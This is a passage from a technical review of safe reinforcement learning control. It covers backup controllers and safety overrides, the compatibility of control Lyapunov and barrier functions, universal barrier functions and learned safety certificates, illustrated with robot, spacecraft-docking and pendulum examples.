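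The critic learns a state's value from the state that follows it, so it needs a chain of transitions from the goal back to the trap. The gap breaks this chain, so the primary controller may learn to finish the route without learning that moving sideways would have led there. Meanwhile, the many transitions at the trap can keep the constraint multipliers rising.

A designer could store the backup's transitions together with the actions it took. BLAC and NLBAC both build on SAC, which is off-policy and so can learn from actions chosen by another controller. But BLAC's Lyapunov network takes only the state as input, so training it on the backup's data would make it partly describe the backup's behaviour. NLBAC's Lyapunov network can also take the action as input, which reduces this problem.

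An advantage of leaving out the backup's data is that the critic estimates what the primary controller would achieve by itself, so the primary controller is less likely to learn to rely on the backup.

A penalty for each takeover would teach the primary controller to avoid the states that lead to one, but not how to escape from them. Its effect also depends on how soon the trigger starts the backup. If the backup starts 100 steps after the robot enters the trap and the discount factor is 0.99, the penalty is discounted to about 37 per cent of its full value at the moment of entry.

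A separate recovery policy can learn to escape the trap without changing the primary controller. NLBAC's backup is such a policy, though it would train on more data from escapes if it had its own data store. Even then, the primary controller might keep entering the trap, so the system would need the recovery policy every time.

### Training with an override and removing it

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 policies, some with safety overrides and some without, using ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm and override. They then tested every policy 100 times with the override and 100 times without it.

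The tasks were keeping a pendulum upright and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. To dock, the spacecraft had to come within 20 metres of its target at no more than 0.2 metres per second. Its speed limit depended on its distance from the target and was about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres.

Some overrides used a formula for the safe set, and others simulated a backup controller. The table covers overrides that switched fully to a backup controller, and shows how often the spacecraft docked after training with PPO. PPO is an on-policy algorithm, meaning it learns from actions chosen by its current policy.

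| Task and type of override | Penalty for interventions | Docked with override | Docked without override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, simulation | no | 92% | 34% |
| 2D, simulation | yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D, simulation | no | 50% | 44% |
| 3D, simulation | yes | 89% | 92% |
| 2D, formula | no | 85% | 83% |
| 2D, formula | yes | 88% | 89% |

When Hamilton and colleagues removed the override, the success rate in the first case fell by 58 percentage points without the penalty and by 27 points with it. Whether a policy came to depend on the override varied with the random seed, and the researchers did not test how the size of the penalty affects this.

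A policy can also depend on the override for safety without this showing in its success rate. In the 2D task with a formula, policies trained without the penalty docked almost as often after the override was removed, but they broke a safety constraint on about 155 of 230 steps per run. Policies trained with the penalty did so on about 1 of 703.

Replacing the policy's action with the override's in the training data worked badly with PPO. In the same 2D task, policies trained this way never docked, and the override intervened on almost every step. In the pendulum task, they lasted all 200 steps with the override but only 65 on average without it. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the frequent corrections kept the policies from exploring alternatives. PPO is also designed to learn from data generated by its own policy, so it is a poor fit for this method.

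One paper found that penalising violations during training, without any override, was consistently among the best methods. When training itself must be safe, it recommends using an override and penalising the policy whenever the override intervenes. Overrides that switched to a backup at the last moment worked better in the long run than filters that made small corrections, possibly because the policy could explore more before the override acted.

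*Learning When to Act* reports a clearer benefit from training with an override. When the researchers removed both the override and its penalty, the policies needed more frequent control updates. The average time between updates fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for the pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a pole balanced on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a quadrotor. One measure of deviation also doubled for the cart and tripled for the quadrotor. Since the test removed the override and the penalty together, it can't show how much each contributed.

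The SAC results are the most relevant to BLAC and NLBAC, but they are limited. In the pendulum task, SAC policies that learned from the override's actions performed as well without the override as with it. In the 2D docking task with a formula, no SAC method docked in more than 6 per cent of tests. The designers of that task had chosen its rewards for PPO, so we can learn little from the failures about how SAC should use a backup's data. Hamilton and colleagues also did not test a separate recovery policy or include a task in which a robot gets trapped behind an obstacle.

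## Designs that prevent the conflict

A system needs a backup controller only if its primary controller can bring it to a state where safety and stability conflict. If the designer can choose a CLF and a CBF so that every state has an action satisfying both, the system needs no switching rule, and neither constraint has to be relaxed.

Bandyopadhyay and Bhasin (2022) argue for such designs in *Safe reinforcement learning control for continuous-time nonlinear systems without a backup controller*. Methods with a backup require the engineer to already have a controller that stabilises the system despite considerable uncertainty, which may be hard to find for a complex machine. Switching also interferes with on-policy learning, as Hamilton and colleagues' PPO results illustrate.

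### When a pair is compatible

Safety and stability don't conflict in a round room without obstacles. Suppose the controller sets the robot's velocity directly, and V is half the squared distance to a goal inside the room. From any point on the wall, driving straight at the goal lowers V and moves the robot away from the wall. But a robot at (1, 0), directly behind the round obstacle, can't lower V while moving away from the obstacle.

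Quartz, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2025), in *A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability*, call a pair strictly compatible if it meets two conditions:

- In every state except the goal, some action makes V fall.
- At every point on the boundary of the safe set, some action makes V fall and h rise at the same time.

The safe set must be bounded, include its boundary and have the goal in its interior. A common action on the boundary is enough to keep the system inside, though many earlier definitions required one throughout the set.

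The round room meets both conditions, but if it contains a pillar, no choice of V and h meets them. A strictly compatible pair would yield a smooth controller that reaches the goal from every safe starting point, and no such controller exists when the room contains a pillar or any other bounded obstacle. Changing V can move the conflict to another point on the pillar's surface but can't remove it.

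### One function for both properties

Quartz and colleagues prove that a strictly compatible pair exists if and only if a single function W can certify both properties. W is 0 at the goal, between 0 and 1 elsewhere inside the safe set, and 1 on the set's boundary. In every state except the goal, some action lowers W. A controller that always lowers W therefore moves the system toward the goal and keeps it in the safe set, because leaving would require W to rise above 1.

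The construction of W starts by combining actions that work near individual points into one smooth controller. This is possible because the safety and stability conditions are both linear in the action, so a weighted average of suitable actions is also suitable. The system under this controller has an ordinary Lyapunov function. W at a state is that function's value there divided by its value where the system's path through the state, followed forwards or backwards in time, crosses the boundary.

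In one example, the system ẋ = −x moves towards zero by itself and is safe between −2 and 1. The Lyapunov function x²/2 is 2 at x = −2 and 0.5 at x = 1, so no single value marks the whole boundary. Dividing the function on each side of zero by its value at that side's boundary gives W = x² for x ≥ 0 and W = x²/4 for x < 0, so W is 1 at both ends.

The theorem is most useful for ruling designs out. If no W exists for a task, every CLF and CBF for it will conflict somewhere, so there is no point searching for a strictly compatible pair. The theorem is less practical for finding W, because the construction requires a controller that already works. It also does not cover safety limits that change over time, such as the positions of the neighbouring cars in the car-following task.

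### What the barrier leaves uncontrolled

A CBF may keep h positive while another part of the state grows without limit. Choi and colleagues give this example, in which the controller has to keep x₁ at or above zero:

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = u, ẋ₃ = 3x₁ + x₂ + ax₃.

With the chosen rates, the CBF keeps both x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ non-negative. Their sum, 3x₁ + x₂, is therefore also non-negative, so the controller cannot push x₃ down. If a is −1, x₃ decays by itself, and in the simulation it settled at 3.75. If a is 1 and x₃ starts above zero, x₃ at least doubles every 0.7 seconds, whatever the controller does within the CBF constraint. Without the safety filter, the same controller stabilised the system in both cases.

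Choi and colleagues call the remaining variables, here x₃, the internal state. Their minimum-phase condition holds if a controller can stabilise the internal state when the barrier lets it push in only one direction. In that case, their proof provides a CLF compatible with the CBF, so the quadratic program with both as hard constraints always has a solution.

This result also assumes that the internal state converges exponentially from every starting point, strongly enough to outweigh the influence of the barrier variables, and that the CBF's decay rates are high enough. The CLF leads to an equilibrium that suits the internal state, which may not be the task's goal. The result guarantees that a suitable action exists, but not that a filtered policy will choose it.

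Choi and colleagues demonstrated the decay-rate condition on a cart that had to keep a pole within 60 degrees of upright. Under an ordinary safety filter, the pole stayed within the limit but the cart drifted away. A controller designed to also stabilise the cart still let it drift when the decay rate was 2, but succeeded when the rate was 10. A machine with weak brakes may need a low rate instead. The car in the earlier braking example, travelling at 10 metres per second, could stop in time only if its gain was at most 1.

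### Actuator limits and model errors

The results of Quartz and colleagues and of Choi and colleagues assume no limit on the size of commands. Consider the system ẋ = x + u, which drifts away from its goal at zero and is safe between −1 and 1. The pair V = ½x² and h = 1 − x² is strictly compatible, since any command below −1 satisfies both the stability and safety conditions at x = 1. But if the actuator is limited to |u| ≤ 0.8, the system can't return from any point more than 0.8 from zero, and the pair is no longer compatible. The designer has to shrink the safe set to less than 0.8 on each side.

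Both results also assume a known model. Suppose a learned model of this system predicts ẋ = 0.9x + u. At x = 1, a command of −0.95 moves the system inward at 0.05 units per second under this model, but the real system moves outward at the same speed. Both conditions therefore need margins for model error. Setting those margins requires an error bound, which fitting a neural network to data doesn't by itself provide.

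### Formulas that combine two controllers

If a compatible pair exists, the controller can find a suitable action without a quadratic program. *Universal Formula Families for Safe Stabilization of Single-Input Nonlinear Systems* (Wang and Krstić, 2026) gives explicit formulas for systems with one command. In these systems, the constraints conflict only if one sets a lower limit that equals or exceeds the upper limit set by the other.

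Wang and Krstić's formulas combine a stabilising law with a safe law. In the earlier one-coordinate system, the target is 0 and the system is safe at or above 1. At x = 3, the CLF requires a velocity of at most −3, and the CBF requires at least −4. A standard stabilising law gives −6, which is unsafe, while the corresponding safe law gives 0, which makes no progress. One of the formulas gives −3.5, halfway between the limits. Another uses a weighted average whose weights change smoothly with the state.

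Below x = 2, where the limits conflict, the modified formulas return the CBF limit, so the system never crosses the safety limit. This gives safety the same priority as a backup controller does, but the command changes continuously, so there is no switch that could chatter.

Wang and Krstić simulated an unstable system with two state variables and a curved safety limit. The constraints were compatible at first, conflicted for a while and then became compatible again. The system reached the goal safely under two combined formulas, but left the safe set under the stabilising law alone. However, the convergence proof requires a goal inside the safe set and covers only starting points near that goal. A system that starts further away may approach the boundary and never return to a region where the constraints are compatible.

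The formulas also assume a known model and no limits on the size of commands. For systems with several commands, Wang and Krstić cite an earlier formula by Ong and Cortés, but it requires computing two integrals over the set of admissible actions.

### Universal barrier functions

Another approach is to build the combined function directly. Romdlony and Jayawardhana proposed a control Lyapunov-barrier function in 2016, but Braun and Kellett later showed that its conditions can hold only if the safe set meets strict requirements. Quartz and colleagues' function W avoids this problem because it exists only for strictly compatible pairs.

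Zinage and Bakolas include actuator limits as well. Their universal barrier function combines the safety margins, the margins on the commands and the CLF condition. To require several margins h₁, h₂ and so on at once, they use a smooth version of the minimum,

h = −(1/β) ln(e^(−βh₁) + e^(−βh₂) + …).

With margins of 0.5 and 0.7 and β = 10, the combined value is about 0.49, slightly below the smaller margin. With β = 1 it is about −0.10, so the function rejects a state and command that satisfy both constraints. A higher β makes the function less conservative. If the system may be in either of two safe regions, a smooth maximum replaces the minimum, so the controller has to satisfy only one region's constraints.

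A universal barrier function depends on the command, so its value changes at a rate that depends on how quickly the command changes. The controller therefore treats the command as part of the state and chooses the command's rate of change. The controller's quadratic program has a single constraint, which can be satisfied if a universal barrier function exists.

Zinage and Bakolas prove that such a design exists under further conditions, but they assume that some controller is both safe and stabilising. They also assume that the forbidden region is unbounded. This excludes an isolated obstacle in open space but allows a pillar in a room, because the forbidden region then includes everything outside the walls.

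### A learned controller without a backup

Bandyopadhyay and Bhasin's method adds a safety term to the learned command. It uses a barrier Lyapunov function B, which is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere and grows without limit towards the edge of the safe set. The command is

u = −½R⁻¹gᵀ(∇V̂ + λ∇B),

where V̂ is the learned estimate of future cost, R sets the price of each command and λ is a constant that the designer chooses. A fixed λ makes the controller simpler but no longer optimal.

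The paper's example for a system that is safe between −1 and 1 is B = ln(1/(1 − x²)). If R, g and λ are all 1, the safety term pushes the system towards zero with a strength of 0.67 at x = 0.5, 4.7 at 0.9 and about 50 at 0.99. If the system's own motion carries it outward at 2 units per second and the learned part of the command is zero, the safety term cancels this motion at about x = 0.78.

The method limits the size of the network's weights, which limits how strongly the learned part can push outward. Close enough to the edge, the safety term is stronger than the learned part and the system's own motion combined. The proof therefore holds even for an untrained network and doesn't depend on how accurately the method has learned the system's motion. This is an important advantage over NLBAC's learned backup, which is weakest at the start of training.

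However, the safety term needs strong actuators. If the actuator in this example can deliver at most 1.5, it can't hold the system against an outward motion of 2. The method also requires an exact model of how commands affect the system, and one step of the proof requires as many independent commands as state variables. A car whose command sets its acceleration doesn't meet that last requirement, because it has two state variables, position and speed, but only one command.

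The method also cannot be used with obstacles such as the pillar, because it requires B to have a nonzero slope everywhere except at the goal. B is infinitely high at both the pillar and the walls, so somewhere behind the pillar there must be a pass between them where the slope is zero. Bandyopadhyay and Bhasin tested the method in simulation on Euler-Lagrange systems, a class of mechanical models. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* describes a related method that also adds a barrier term to the command and whose tests included collision avoidance.

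### NLBAC's learned barrier certificate

Zhao and colleagues designed the version of NLBAC without a backup for tasks that have no ready-made CBF. They prove that the discounted sum of a suitable signal can serve as the barrier certificate for this version. Many earlier methods for learning barriers needed a model of the system or precise labels for safe and unsafe states.

In a simplified version, the signal is 1 at a violation and 0 elsewhere, and each run ends at its first violation. The discounted sum is then zero in states from which the policy never causes a violation, and positive in states from which it might. Zhao and colleagues prove that if each update follows their method, the set of states where the policy maintains safety never shrinks and the reward never gets worse. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the policy eventually becomes optimal. These proofs apply to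 the idealised method, but the practical algorithm approximates the policy and the certificate with neural networks.

They also claim that the policy learns to avoid infeasible states, where progress towards the goal would immediately violate safety. The proof assumes that the trained policy has a positive chance of choosing progress in such a state. If this chance is 20 per cent, the infeasible state has a certificate value of about 0.2 in the simplified version. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state that always leads to it ten steps later has a value of about 0.18. To keep these values down, the policy has to turn away before it reaches the infeasible state.

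But if the policy always gives up progress there, as when a robot always stops behind the obstacle, no violation follows and the value stays at zero. The certificate then classifies the trap as safe, so the safety constraint does not keep the policy out of it. The argument therefore applies to a controller that crosses the safety limit, but not to one that gets stuck short of its goal.

NLBAC's policy samples its actions at random, so it plausibly has a positive chance of choosing progress, but that chance may be very small. If the policy chooses progress in one visit out of 10,000, the first violation takes 10,000 visits on average. On a real machine, each violation could be a collision. The theory also assumes that a safe route to the goal exists, and learning to avoid infeasible states doesn't help a robot that starts in one.

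### Learning to stabilise and avoid

A learning method can also evaluate a whole path instead of requiring progress at every step. So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, minimise the total cost of reaching and staying in a goal region, while requiring that the path never enter a forbidden region.

One design rewrites the control problem using a cost budget z. For each budget, the policy minimises the larger of the worst constraint violation along the path and the amount by which the total cost exceeds z. An outer search then finds the smallest budget for which this minimum is zero or less.

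The table applies this to three made-up paths for a robot behind an obstacle. A positive violation measures how far the path enters the obstacle, and a negative one measures how far it stays clear of it.

| Path | Total cost | Worst violation | Result with z = 9 | Result with z = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Detour | 11 | −0.2 | 2 | −0.2 |
| Stop at the edge | 100 | 0 | 91 | 88 |

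With a budget of 9, the best result is 1, so no path is both safe and within budget. With a budget of 12, the detour succeeds, and the outer search finds that 11 is the smallest sufficient budget. The robot may move away from the goal during the detour because the method doesn't require a decrease at every step. The method also has no multiplier that could grow without limit. If every path causes a violation, the policy minimises the worst violation when the budget is large enough.

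In simulation, So and Fan tested the method on tasks ranging from simple examples to an F-16 fighter jet with 17 state variables. They report that it was at least as safe as existing methods and improved stability performance tenfold, because it reached the goal region from many more starting points. These test results don't guarantee that the trained networks will work from every state.

### Choosing between prevention and a backup

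Preventing the conflict works best when the safe set has no holes, the actuators are strong and the engineer has an accurate model. The round room meets these conditions, so a backup controller there would add little benefit, and the engineer would have to verify a switching rule and a second controller.

Around an isolated obstacle, the command has to change abruptly somewhere. A backup can provide this change, but so could a single policy whose command jumps from left to right behind the obstacle.

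A learned certificate can replace the model, but training it requires enough examples of constraint violations. The engineer can collect these in a simulator, but the certificate's quality then depends on how well the simulator matches the machine. A verified backup can protect the machine while the primary policy is still poor. The backup also requires a model, but only one accurate enough to predict the backup manoeuvre.

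Some systems have no valid fallback. For example, once an insulin pump has delivered too large a dose, no backup controller that acts only through the pump can correct it, so the primary controller has to avoid the overdose.
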